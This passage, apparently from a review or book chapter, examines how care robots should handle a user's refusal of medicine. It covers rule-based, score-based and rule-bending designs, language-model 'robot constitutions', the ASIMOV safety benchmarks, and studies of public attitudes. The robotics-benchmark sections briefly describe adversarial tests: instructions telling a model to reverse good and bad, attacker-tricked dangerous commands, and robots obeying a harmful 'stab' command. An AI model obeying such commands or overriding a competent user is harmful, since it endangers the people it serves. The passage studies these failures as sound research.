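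The researchers tested the system with nine rules for the rehabilitation robot that works with diabetes patients. None of the rules concerns refused medicine, but two involve a similar conflict over food. If a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why she cannot eat yet. If her glucose is low, it instead gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse. If she wants something outside her diet at mealtime, the robot explains why she should keep to the diet and brings the prescribed meal. It brings a different approved food instead if her exercise results allow it or she is particularly distressed. As with the curtains, the rules give her more choice when she is upset than when she has made a calm, informed decision.

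In 750 simulated test cases, the system always produced the obligations that the rules required. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, with less than two spent evaluating the rules. The researchers also generated 110 artificial sets of rules, the largest with 60 rules and 1,200 clauses. The time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This growth hardly matters for realistic sets of rules, and a tenth of a second is negligible for a decision about insulin that unfolds over hours.

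The perfect score shows that the software applies the rules as written, but not that the rules are good, because the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules. They also fed the conditions to the software directly, so the robot never had to recognise distress in a real person. In a separate demonstration, a humanoid robot called ARI followed one rule about exercise. That prototype did not yet implement time limits, which any rule about refused insulin would need.

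The evidence for the content of the rules comes from interviews with four academics who had published on SLEEC methods. They found the rules generally clear and correct and suggested improvements. But they disagreed about a clause that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without her consent. Two thought it protected her autonomy, while a third considered it a legal requirement. The researchers adopted the third expert's view. No patients or clinicians took part in the interviews.

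The order of the exceptions can also produce unexpected results. In SLEEC@run.time, the robot checks a later exception only if all the earlier ones apply. One mealtime rule makes the robot remind a patient to eat if she is not ready. The exceptions are, in order, that she is asleep, in REM sleep, and at risk of hypoglycaemia, and the last makes the robot alert the nurse. A patient who is awake and at risk gets only a reminder, because the first exception does not apply.

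The researchers defend this kind of ordering for the exercise rule, where it prevents needless interruptions, and they would handle severe physical problems outside the SLEEC rules. In Calinescu and colleagues' version of the language, however, a single applicable exception replaces the default, so the robot would alert the nurse about the patient who is awake. Stakeholders could therefore agree on the wording of the rule without knowing how the robot would behave.

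## Weighing each case as it arises

People who write rules for a robot have to foresee the situations it will meet, such as a patient being awake, late for lunch and at risk of hypoglycaemia. Other designers leave more of the decision until the robot has to act, when it predicts the result of each available action and chooses the action with the best one. These designers need less foresight, but somebody still has to specify what counts as a good result.

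### Scoring the outcomes

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes an experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield gave a humanoid robot a "consequence engine", a program containing a model of the robot and its surroundings. Every few seconds, the engine predicted the result of the robot's next action and gave a large negative score to any result that broke one of Asimov's three laws. Injury to a human scored worst. If a plan scored badly, the engine interrupted it and set new goals.

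For a refused medicine, a robot of this type could override the refusal only if

p × s > w × c.

Here p is how much the dose would lower the probability of serious harm, s is how severe that harm would be, c is how bad it would be for the user to be overridden, and w is the weight the designer gives to c.

The following numbers are invented. On a scale from 0 to 100, the severity of ketoacidosis might be 80, and by mid-afternoon an injection might lower its probability by 0.3. Respecting the refusal then has an expected harm of 0.3 × 80 = 24. If being held down for an injection is a burden of 20 to the woman and w is 1, the weighted burden is 20, so the robot injects her. If w is 1.25, the weighted burden is 25 and the robot leaves her alone. The decision changes at w = 1.2, with no change in the woman or her diabetes. For the vitamin, a probability of 0.001 and a severity of 10 give an expected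 harm of 0.01. If forcing the tablet on her is also a burden of 20, the robot would do so only if w were below 0.0005.

The insulin verdict is so sensitive partly because the robot has only two options. Suppose it can also call a nurse, which would leave an expected harm of 8 and cause the woman a privacy loss of 5. The robot picks the action with the lowest sum of remaining harm and weighted loss, which is 24 for accepting the refusal, 8 + 5w for calling the nurse and 20w for injecting. Calling the nurse is best for every weight between about 0.53 and 3.2, so designers who disagree considerably about autonomy could still agree on what this robot should do.

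Like Townsend and colleagues' rule for critical medicines, the formula leaves out decision-making capacity. To comply with English law, the robot would have to rule out the injection, whatever the scores, unless someone qualified had found that she lacked capacity.

Nallur also warns that such a robot's ethics are extremely fragile. A small change in the code, even a typing error that the computer accepts, could reverse its priorities. In the example, typing 0.1 instead of 1 for the weight would make the robot inject people rather than call nurses.

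### The bathroom dilemma

Scores alone give a user little assurance that the robot will do as she says, but rules alone can produce terrible results in situations nobody foresaw. In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2023) tried to combine the two. They borrowed pro-social rule bending from research on workplaces, where employees sometimes deliberately break a rule to help someone.

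In one simulation, a robot follows an elderly resident around her home and records her daily activities so that clinicians can spot cognitive problems. She goes into the bathroom and tells it not to follow. Her visits last ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five. This time she has been inside for more than fifteen minutes. The robot can stay outside, go in, or go to its charging station.

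A rule-based governor, a module that allows or blocks actions proposed by the rest of the software, enforces three rules. The robot may not enter a room she has told it to stay out of until she lifts the ban. It must move out of her way when she tells it to, and it may not go to charge while its battery is above 25 percent.

Another module scores each action for autonomy, well-being and the robot's availability, which depends on its battery. The autonomy score is highest when the robot obeys her and lowest when it physically restrains her. The well-being score falls the longer she is out of sight, at a rate that depends on her usual time in the room, her health and her past emergencies. The robot also looks up the three most similar cases in a collection of earlier cases with expert opinions, which an experienced elder-care practitioner checked. Whoever sets up the robot gives it a "character"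 by rating each value from 1 to 10. In the experiment, well-being got 9, and autonomy and availability each got 3.

The robot may bend a rule only if the expert opinions support it and the action fits the robot's character. To fit, the action must serve the value the experts had in mind well enough, without lowering any other value below a minimum.

Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with one that only follows the rules and one that only adds up the scores. Each step of the simulation represents 30 seconds.

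| Situation | Follows rules | Adds up scores | Bends rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ten-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| Twenty-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| Ten-minute visit, three past emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

If the resident has collapsed, the robot that follows rules waits outside indefinitely, and the one that adds up scores goes in almost two hours after the one that bends rules. The scores explain most of this delay. Leaving the battery aside, going in earns −0.7 for disobeying her and 0.7 for checking on her, which cancel out. Staying out earns 1 for obeying her, so it scores higher until the well-being score has fallen almost to its minimum of −1. In another case, where the battery is low, the robot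 that adds up scores leaves her straight away to recharge. The robot that bends rules stays close for as long as it can, recharges, and then goes to check on her.

The twenty-minute visit counts against rule bending. Ramanayake and Nallur admit that the robot violated the resident's autonomy in that case without any gain, and it would do so often. If the lengths of her visits follow a normal distribution, about 16 percent last longer than fifteen minutes, which is roughly when the robot goes in. If she uses the bathroom six times a day, the robot would walk in on her about once a day.

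They count the last situation as a success, because the robot took her history into account. But she comes out safely after her usual ten minutes, so this is another intrusion without a benefit. (The entry at step 82 is also hard to reconcile with a ten-minute visit, since she should have left the bathroom long before then.)

A robot that could knock would avoid most of this. If she answers that she is fine, it can keep waiting, and if she doesn't answer, it has a much better reason to go in. In 2022, Ramanayake and Nallur had pointed out that the right behavior depends on the actions available to the robot, but their simulation left out both knocking and calling a care worker.

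If a woman tells a care robot to stay out while she uses the bathroom and then falls and breaks her hip, the argument for entering is that she may no longer want the instruction obeyed. She probably didn't mean it to cover such an emergency. Refusing insulin is different if she has heard her glucose reading and still says no, because she has already taken the danger into account.

### A robot with an adjustable character

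In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur applied the same design to medication and varied the robot's character. Virtue ethics judges conduct by the character behind it and holds that people learn to act well by observing good examples. In the robot, a practitioner's opinions on past cases serve as the examples, and a few numbers represent the character.

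The simulated resident puts off a reminder to take her medicine, then acknowledges it but does not take the dose. The robot's rules require it to obey her instructions and to report her to an off-site care worker if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the dose. For autonomy, obeying an instruction scores 1, recording the missed dose without reporting it 0.5, reporting it −0.7 and physically restraining her −1. Each further reminder lowers the score by another 0.1, so the seventh scores −0.7, the same as a report.

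The character consists of a preference for autonomy, a preference for well-being and a tolerance for risk. If the experts favor bending a rule to protect one value, the other value must not fall below

(C − 10) / 10,

where C is the robot's preference for that other value. Suppose they favor recording a missed dose instead of reporting it, for the sake of autonomy. A robot with a well-being preference of 9 rejects this if the well-being score is below −0.1, whereas one with a preference of 3 accepts anything down to −0.7. The risk setting imposes a separate limit, which rises from about 0.03 at a setting of 1 to 1 at a setting of 10.

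Ramanayake and Nallur tested robots with four different characters in cases involving a painkiller, a blood pressure medicine and insulin, each with either no earlier missed doses or two. With insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as the resident had acknowledged a reminder without taking the dose. The expert opinions agreed with the reporting rule, so even the robot that most favored autonomy had no reason to make an exception.

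The settings changed the robots' behavior in only three of the six cases: both painkiller cases and the first missed dose of blood pressure medicine. When the resident first skipped the painkiller, the closest case to a refused vitamin, the robot that favored autonomy and tolerated risk recorded the missed dose after several reminders. A robot that favored well-being alerted the care worker after a second acknowledged reminder. Oddly, a robot that favored autonomy but tolerated very little risk would neither drop the matter nor report it, so it kept reminding her. A care home that chose this setting to protect its residents' freedom could therefore subject them to more reminders.

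Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Of their 48 ratings, 47 were between 3 and 5, and the other was a 2 for a robot that kept asking about the painkiller. The average was about 4.7 for insulin and 3.5 for the painkiller. But the ethicists had to consider the robot's character, rules and expert opinions, so a high rating partly means the robot behaved consistently with its settings. One of them marked down two robots for being too cautious and thought that a character so focused on autonomy should have overruled the experts.

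The simulated resident also never refuses anything. She can only snooze or acknowledge a reminder, and she acknowledges reminders for medicine that she then doesn't take. If the medicine is insulin, that is a good reason to alert someone, because she may have forgotten or become confused. But that behavior provides no evidence about what the robot should do when she says, "I know what this is for, and I don't want it."

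### Objections to the scores

Scoring requires a common unit for autonomy and harm, and there may not be one. If Nagel is right that some values come from sources that cannot always be compared, a score of −0.7 for reporting a missed dose doesn't measure anything. The robot still has to act, and any consistent way of acting implies some relative weighting of the two values, but that weighting need not be correct. Ramanayake and Nallur's minimums partly address this problem, since no gain in well-being can justify bending a rule if autonomy falls below its minimum, but somebody still has to choose the minimums.

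Another objection concerns adding up the weights of separate moral factors. The philosopher James Rachels compared a man who drowns his cousin with one who finds his cousin drowning and just watches. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected that arguments of this form depend on the assumption that a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases can make none in any other. He argued that a factor's importance may depend on which other factors are present.

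For example, the firmness of a refusal can count for or against leaving someone alone. If a woman understands what insulin does, a firm and repeated refusal is a stronger reason for the robot to leave her alone than a hesitant one. If another woman refuses because she believes the robot is poisoning her, greater firmness suggests a more entrenched delusion and is a reason to call someone. An additive score gives firmness one fixed weight, so it will be wrong for one of these women whether that weight is positive or negative.

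Designers can avoid simple addition. The formula above already multiplies probability by severity, and a collection of expert cases can capture interactions between features because the robot compares whole situations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends addition, arguing that the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features, as long as one counts only features that have value in their own right. Her firmness would not count, because it matters only as evidence of what she really wants. Schwarz may be right about value, but his argument gives a robot little help, because the robot cannot observe what she really wants. It has to rely on evidence like her firmness, so it still needs to account for interactions.

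The predictions are also uncertain. In the two-option example with w = 1, the robot injects if p is above 0.25, but few robots could tell a probability of 0.2 from one of 0.3. Errors in p are likely to be largest when the robot has misunderstood the situation, for instance if it doesn't know that she has already injected herself with another pen. A sensible robot would estimate a range for p. If that range ran from 0.15 to 0.45, the decision would depend on which end was right, and the robot should look for more information or call someone who can.

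Finally, whoever adjusts the weights makes the moral choice. In the bathroom simulation, this is anyone authorised to set up the robot, which could be the care home, and the resident has no say in the 9 for well-being or the 3 for autonomy. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), people rated how much control they would feel over household robots with different kinds of autonomy. Users could keep their sense of agency if they programmed the robot themselves instead of relying on a third party to control it. This supports letting the user choose the weights, as Misselhorn's moral avatar does. If a resident chooses a 9 for autonomy and the care home later changes it to a 3, the robot should tell her. Defenders of adjustable weights can reply that every robot has some default setting, so a robot without them does not avoid the problem.

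### Robots run by language models

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue the text it is given. In a robot, it receives the user's words, camera images and a written description of the task, and produces an answer or a plan. Google's Gemini Robotics 2 platform combines one model that interprets the scene with two that control the body and hands, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. Designers of such a system don't have to assign autonomy a numerical value. The model weighs considerations such as autonomy and harm prevention as it produces its answer, and its training and instructions determine how.

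Developers can influence the model's decisions by putting written principles at the start of its instructions, so that they are included every time it makes a decision. They can also use the principles in training. In a method known as Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles, and is then trained on the revisions.

Google tried the first way in AutoRT, a system that proposed tasks for robots. The Independent's *Google reveals plan to try and stop robots from killing humans* (2024) quotes AutoRT's "Robot Constitution", which begins with Asimov's prohibition on injuring people and rules out any task involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. A robot that followed these rules could not hand anyone an insulin pen. Google still added a limit on force and a human supervisor with an off switch.

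Rules this broad would be useless in a care home. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, therefore had models write longer constitutions from pictures of everyday scenes. One model edited a harmless picture to add a danger, such as a small child next to the robot, and wrote rules that would prevent an accident. Other models merged the rules, looked for situations in which a rule would give the wrong result, and amended it. For example, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot from performing a life-saving operation because surgery injures the patient, so the amended version lets the robot minimise harm.

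The first of the 64 rules in one of these constitutions requires the robot always to prioritize people's safety and well-being. Another requires it to "obtain consent before performing any actions", and others require it to follow instructions, give safety reminders and ask human supervisors for guidance in complex tasks. When a user refuses insulin, the consent rule forbids an injection and the safety rule seems to favor one. Unlike a SLEEC rule, neither has an "unless" clause, so the model has to decide whether "always prioritize" overrides the need for consent, and two models might decide differently. Asking the nurse is compatible with most of the rules.

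Sermanet and colleagues expect people to review the rules and adapt them to local law and culture, and they don't recommend a universal constitution. A care home could therefore add a rule that a competent user's refusal is final.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals more directly with a user's right to take risks. If a person wants help with something legal that would endanger only that person, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. The principle concerns requests, mostly in conversation. A developer who accepts it has even more reason to let a competent user refuse insulin, because leaving someone alone requires less justification than helping them do something dangerous. The principle would not justify bringing a second dose to a user who has forgotten taking the first.

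Google's robotics documents discuss preventing injuries more than a user's right to risk one. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safety, from common-sense reasoning about dangers to automatic collision avoidance. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for a system that interprets scenes for robots, Google DeepMind tells customers not to use Google's robotics models for safety-critical work and gives healthcare as an example. A company that used one to manage a patient's insulin would therefore violate Google's conditions. It is less clear whether reminding someone to take a vitamin counts as safety-critical healthcare.

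### What the safety tests measure

The ASIMOV Benchmark, which Sermanet and colleagues released with their constitutions, tests whether a model can tell if an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Many of the situations come from American hospital records of injuries. In one, a 68-year-old woman wants something from the top shelf of her closet, and the instruction is to stand on the very edge of a chair. In another, a man slicing carrots forgets to use the guard.

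Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgments 83.6 percent of the time without a constitution, and 87.7 percent of the time with the constitution that had the best overall result. The difference was much larger when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey any constitution it was given. Agreement was then 33.6 percent without the constitution and 80.9 percent with it. Detailed written rules seem to matter most when the model's own judgment is unreliable.

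The benchmark measures whether a model can identify imprudent actions, not whether it can judge when to interfere. A robot that classifies standing on the edge of a chair as a bad idea may warn the woman, fetch the object for her or block her way, and the benchmark does not distinguish between these responses. Asimov's three laws scored 85.1 percent, almost as much as the best constitution, although a robot that followed them literally might never let its user do anything risky. The benchmark therefore probably doesn't penalise paternalism much.

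Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested later models on an improved version, ASIMOV-2.0. In one scenario, a three-year-old has taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case, and the proposed action is to tell her. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely type of injury in such written scenarios 92.3 percent of the time on average. They did worse at judging how an action would change the danger, where the best models scored about 74 percent. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower in video than in text, and Claude's was 27 points lower.

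Jindal and colleagues also had models point to objects in pictures while following a stated physical limit, such as a maximum weight the robot could lift. The best model violated the limit in 38.6 percent of cases, and the worst in 75 percent. The test did not include rules about consent, but it suggests that putting an instruction in a robot's prompt does not ensure that the robot will follow it. These figures are from September 2025, and Google DeepMind reports that the model it released in July 2026 is significantly better at following safety instructions.

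Other tests check whether a robot will carry out a harmful command. Google's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests the detection of commands that would lead to harm. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes tests by Robocurve. In one, a robot with a baguette and a baby doll in front of it was told to stab the object that wasn't the bread. The robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27 percent of tests, and in 88 percent when the researchers blurred the camera images. These tests are relevant to the request for a second dose of insulin, because there too the safe response is to decline.

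None of these benchmarks appears to test what a robot does when a competent adult refuses help. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) comes closer, but it tests text conversations about caregiving. In some versions, a speaker presses a professional to accept an inferior course of action, either by saying that nothing else is manageable or by citing a deeply held belief. The concern, as the title suggests, is that a model will give in too easily. But when a competent adult refuses insulin, the robot should explain the danger and then accept the refusal. If developers trained a model only to resist pressure, a robot using it might never accept a refusal.

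A better test would repeat the same refusal but change the facts behind it. The user might refuse insulin after correctly explaining what could happen, refuse it because she thinks she has already had it, or refuse a vitamin. The robot should lose points for using force in the first case, failing to correct the user's mistake in the second, or calling a nurse in the third. *ARC* (2026) identifies a related gap in ASIMOV-Agentic, which does not establish what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. For insulin, that depends on the prescription and on what the user has agreed to.

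### Predictability and explanation

With a short set of fixed rules, engineers can check beforehand whether the robot could ever inject someone who refuses. They cannot do this for a language model, because nobody can list every sentence and camera image it might receive. Tests can show that it behaved well many times, but a user's accent or reasons may differ from any in the tests. Ramanayake and Nallur's robots are more predictable, although an outsider might not have guessed that one of them would repeatedly remind someone about a painkiller.

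A written constitution does not automatically make a model predictable. The constitution that scored best overall has 128 rules and about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Few users or nurses would read it before deciding whether to trust the robot. A constitution with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters scored almost as well, averaging 82.3 percent across the normal and reversed instructions, compared with 84.3 percent for the longer one. A care home should prefer the shorter one because residents' families could read it and object.

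One strength of language models is that they can explain their decisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* claims that the model's written reasoning makes its decisions more transparent. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model that checked instructions refused to let someone cut a banana. It had treated the banana as a fragile item, and it cited the rule it had applied. The decision was silly, but the explanation showed which rule needed changing. However, a model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its answer. A robot could say that it called the nurse because of a high glucose reading when it was really responding to the user's angry tone.

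The medication robot's explanations are stiffer than a language model's but easier to verify. The robot states which rules an action breaks, whether the experts approved and whether the risk was acceptable, and it records the earlier cases that influenced the decision. If it reported a missed vitamin because the nearest case involved heart medicine, a technician could find that case and correct it. The user would probably find "the value tradeoff is not satisfactory" less helpful than a plain sentence from a language model.

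The methods can work together. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks every instruction before it reaches the robot's body. They did not build the whole system, but they tested a second model as a checker on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the first model into giving a dangerous command. With some constitutions the checker caught every dangerous command, though seven situations are very few. For refused insulin, the checker could be a fixed rule instead of a language model, blocking any injection while the user is refusing. The language model could then choose how to ask her, what to explain and whether a neighbour might help. The robot should also have a fixed deadline for calling a nurse, because a model that keeps trying to persuade her may call too late.

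## What users, carers and the public want robots to do

The people who write a care robot's rules or set its weights can ask those who will live with the robot what they want from it. Several research teams have asked older people, relatives, nurses and members of the public. Few people have encountered a robot that could override them, so the researchers mostly used invented cases.

### Marie's drinks

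The European project ACCOMPANY, for which Sorell and Draper ranked a robot's values, held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The 122 participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers who looked after a relative or neighbour, and 37 professional caregivers (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016, *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*).

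The groups discussed Marie, a 78-year-old who lives alone and has leg ulcers that heal better if she moves around. Her robot suggests walks to the window, reminds her to take her antibiotics and put her leg up, and fetches bottles of water. Her nurse would prefer her to walk to the kitchen and let the robot carry the drink back. But walking is uncomfortable and Marie is afraid of falling, so she stays in her chair and tells the nurse she is moving more. The groups considered how far the robot may go to change this, for instance by refusing to fetch a drink unless she comes along.

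Most older participants thought the user should always stay in control, even of decisions that others consider bad. One French participant said, "if they say 'no' it should be 'no'". Informal carers mostly agreed, but thought it less important to let people with cognitive impairments decide for themselves. Professional caregivers made a similar exception, and some also wanted the robot to go against a user's wishes when her safety was at risk.

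The researchers recruited only older people without cognitive decline, so the older groups included nobody covered by the first exception. The study therefore doesn't show whether people with cognitive decline share the carers' view that such people should have less say.

The conflict in Marie's case is mainly between autonomy and long-term independence, rather than between autonomy and immediate safety. A robot that fetches everything may leave her too weak to manage at home, which would eventually reduce her choices. Bedaf and colleagues compare such a robot to a wedge that widens the gap between what a person can do and what she needs to do. The older people's groups did not mention this risk, but carers did, because they knew clients who had stopped doing things for themselves once somebody was there to help.

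Withholding drinks could harm Marie sooner than sitting still would. Some older participants in Birmingham worried that she would become dehydrated if she stayed in her chair anyway, and an informal carer objected that she might be incapacitated. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to bring the drink. Once Marie learns that it will, the threat achieves little. A robot that withheld breakfast until its user took her insulin would be using the same method, and missing the meal would be dangerous if she had already injected herself.

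All three kinds of participants found reminders to take medicine useful, but they disliked nagging. A Dutch participant imagined the robot standing beside her chair during a thrilling film and telling her to walk. One group of Dutch informal carers wanted the robot only to give reminders, even to a user who needed to do physiotherapy exercises. These answers support a reminder for both the insulin and the vitamin, but not a long series of reminders.

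Bedaf and colleagues seem too optimistic in thinking that their participants can represent the general population. The participants were partly self-selected, and 79 percent were women. All those outside Birmingham had taken part in earlier ACCOMPANY groups or robot tests. Some groups had a dominant speaker. The discussions are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many people hold each view.

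### Louis and the alarm

*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) analyses the same 21 groups, so the two papers are not independent evidence, though this one counts 123 participants. It covers three more cases. Frank is 89 and has one friend left to talk to about fishing, and his daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online forum. Nina has become rude since her stroke, and her robot withholds help until she says please. Louis is 75, falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help.

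In Louis's case, autonomy conflicts with safety. He recently lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to take turns staying with him. They want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, but Louis objects because he doesn't want them rushing over every time.

The predominant view in all the groups was that the robot should summon help after a fall even if the user had told it not to. Participants found it odd that a robot carer could be present and do nothing. The compromise they suggested most often was to give the user time to get up first, and one professional proposed an alarm after ten minutes in the same place. The user could adjust the delay within narrow limits and perhaps choose whom the robot notified, but could not turn the alarm off.

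This finding is more credible because it partly went against what Draper and Sorell expected. They had given autonomy priority, but concluded from the groups that safety may matter more than they had supposed. However, they had designed the cases around six values they had already proposed, and they coded the transcripts partly by looking for those values. They admit that the choice of cases almost certainly biased the results, so it is unsurprising that participants seemed to add no new values.

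An alarm goes against Louis's instructions but doesn't physically force anything on him, and he can still send the helpers away. Draper and Sorell themselves extend the idea to medicine, and say that the robot should raise the alarm if missed doses become dangerous. That would mean telling a nurse about the refused insulin but not about the vitamin. The cases differ, because Louis may be lying on the floor wishing somebody would come, whereas a woman who has just refused insulin at breakfast can phone for help if she changes her mind. Her situation is closer to his in the evening, when she is vomiting and may be too ill to call.

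Participants were less willing to let the robot improve people's characters or habits. Many disapproved of the way Nina's robot taught her manners, and one found it "scary" that a machine would withhold help. Participants worried less about human carers trying to change someone's mind, because a human can negotiate. One suggested showing Frank the fishing forum by pretending to have pressed the wrong button on the robot. Frank might enjoy the forum, but he could object only after he had been shown it.

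Draper and Sorell also warn that a gentler method, offering to "do it together", can ignore a person's reason for refusing. If someone stays in because she is afraid of tripping, walking with her addresses that reason. But if she dislikes walking in the rain, offering to get wet with her ignores her reason and treats her like a stubborn child. A robot that cheerfully offers to "do the insulin together" makes the same mistake if the user refused because she has already injected herself.

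### Roles and agreements

Participants often decided what a robot should do by comparing it to someone with a familiar job. They thought a robot acting as a servant should do as it was told, but one acting as a nurse should not help a patient gamble. One older participant said that letting Louis play poker through the robot was like a nurse coming in and proposing a game. These comparisons explain some of the disagreement, but they do not settle which job the robot has. If the same robot brings both tea and insulin, its user may reasonably think of it as a servant for the first task and a nurse for the second.

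Many participants also assumed that the user had agreed to certain rules before the robot arrived. This helped them reconcile the view that she should always be in control with the view that she should put up with a robot that seems to nag. They thought that if she chose the robot knowing it would nag, she should cooperate with it.

A user's agreement to have a robot justifies less the less free she was to decline. An older participant in Hertfordshire assumed that nobody had told Marie to choose between the robot and a care home. An informal carer at the same site imagined Louis signing an agreement to have the robot instead of going into a care home. A signature given on those terms is weak evidence of what he wants. Agreeing to have a robot also doesn't mean agreeing to everything it may later do. A user could accept insulin reminders and a call to her daughter without consenting to an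 injection.

Draper and Sorell suggest a more careful procedure, in which the provider explains what the robot can do, asks the user which functions would be useful, and tells her how she can refuse or stop cooperating. She can normally veto who receives her data. She might also try living with the robot, and then without it, before she decides. If she repeatedly breaks the agreement, the provider discusses the evidence with her and perhaps removes the robot.

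Many participants thought it fair to take the robot away if a public authority was paying for it and the user ignored the robot. The question of who owns the robot also came up in the Open Roboethics poll about fetching alcohol or junk food. An owner who takes the robot back does not override the user's refusal, but if the user cannot get out of bed without the robot, the threat of losing it puts heavy pressure on her to accept the insulin.

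### Forced medication by a nurse or a robot

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied robots forcing medicine on people, a more extreme case than Marie's or Louis's. They conducted 30 interviews and a series of experiments, mainly in Finland.

An anthropologist interviewed residents aged 69 to 97 in nine care homes and read them a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates an unwilling patient. The most common reactions were aversion, fear and unpleasantness. Many residents concentrated so much on the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse because she would know what she was doing. Many others said that a human could at least explain herself, and one 73-year-old woman pointed out that a nurse could ask the doctor what the order meant. A robot that let the patient speak to the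 doctor would partly address that complaint. But the residents heard only the version in which the robot used force, so the interviews don't show how they would have judged a robot that accepted the patient's refusal.

In the experiments, participants read a story set in 2035 in which a chief physician orders a nurse called Lena to medicate a patient who refuses. Lena is either a human or a robot, and she either forces the patient to take the medicine or disobeys the doctor. Participants then rated her conduct from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was morally right, necessary or inhumane.

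The table's last two columns give effect sizes (partial eta squared), the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the effects of the other factors are set aside. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The last column shows how much the effect of forcing depended on whether Lena was a robot.

| Participants | What else varied | Forcing or not | Forcing × robot |
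|---|---|---|---|
| 135 in a library | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 981 online | Lena's competence | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 267 in a library | Whether the patient died | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 500 online | Whether the doctor was human or an AI | 0.17 | 0.06 |

(The abstract gives a total of 2,150 participants, but these samples add up to 1,883.)

In all four experiments, participants approved less of giving the medicine by force than of respecting the refusal, and they judged a robot that used force more harshly than a human who did. This gap between robot and human was about one point on the seven-point scale in the first experiment and between 0.56 and 0.70 points in the next two. Participants did not consistently judge robots more harshly than humans for respecting the refusal.

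Describing the robot as highly competent in another variation did not remove the gap, which suggests that people did not object to the robot only because they thought it was bad at its job. Competence did affect judgments of humans. Participants preferred that an incompetent human nurse follow the doctor's order, perhaps because they trusted the doctor's judgment more than hers.

In the third experiment, the patient was either unchanged or dead the next day, and participants were not told that Lena had caused the death. They rated her conduct lower if the patient died, but they still rated the robot that used force lower than the human. A designer can expect the same reaction to a death if a robot respects a user's competent refusal of insulin and the user dies, even if the decision was correct on the facts available at the time.

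The gap also remained when an AI replaced the human doctor. Participants approved of disobedience more when an AI had given the order, and most when the nurse disobeying it was a robot. So they did not simply want machines to obey medical instructions.

A further experiment in the appendix surveyed 403 people through Finnish student mailing lists and varied how likable Lena was. This time forcing the medicine had no significant effect overall, but the penalty for a robot that used force was 0.10, larger than in the other experiments. The evidence that people judge robots more harshly for using force is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they disapprove of force in general.

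The story also doesn't closely match the insulin case. The patient is already in involuntary treatment, so readers may doubt that he or she can make the decision. But Lena knows from experience, or from her database, that the medicine is not absolutely indispensable, so the stakes are closer to those in the vitamin case. People who condemn force here might accept it for a confused patient who will die without insulin. The wording may also have made the robot seem colder, since the human Lena "decides" and the robot "calculates".

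### A robot that insists

In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) adapted Lena's story to home care. Her patient, Mrs M., has a physical illness but no cognitive problems, and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then either respects the decision or, without using force, tells Mrs M. that she will have to take the medicine.

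The 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, each read one version and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| Judgment of Lena | Respects the refusal | Insists | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.08 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.25 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.02 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.01 |

People found it more acceptable for Lena to respect the refusal and rated Lena as much warmer for doing so, but also as slightly less competent and trustworthy. The last two differences are small, but a company that tests its products by asking people which robot they trust more could be misled into choosing the one that insists.

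Insisting was less acceptable, but its average of 4.54 was still above the midpoint of 4. The acceptance score also partly measured warmth, because it included whether Lena was sympathetic and nice. The result supports a preference for accepting a competent patient's refusal, but not the stronger claim that people think a robot must never press a patient.

Unlike the Finnish experiments, this one found no significant difference in acceptance between the human and the robot. This may be because the robot here only talked insistently, whereas the Finnish experiments involved forced medication. But the studies also differ in country, setting and patient, so this explanation is a guess. Soares and colleagues did find that participants held the human more responsible than the robot (4.44 versus 3.30). People may instead blame those who direct or program the robot, as two thirds of the Finnish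 residents held the doctor or the programmer responsible for the forced medication.

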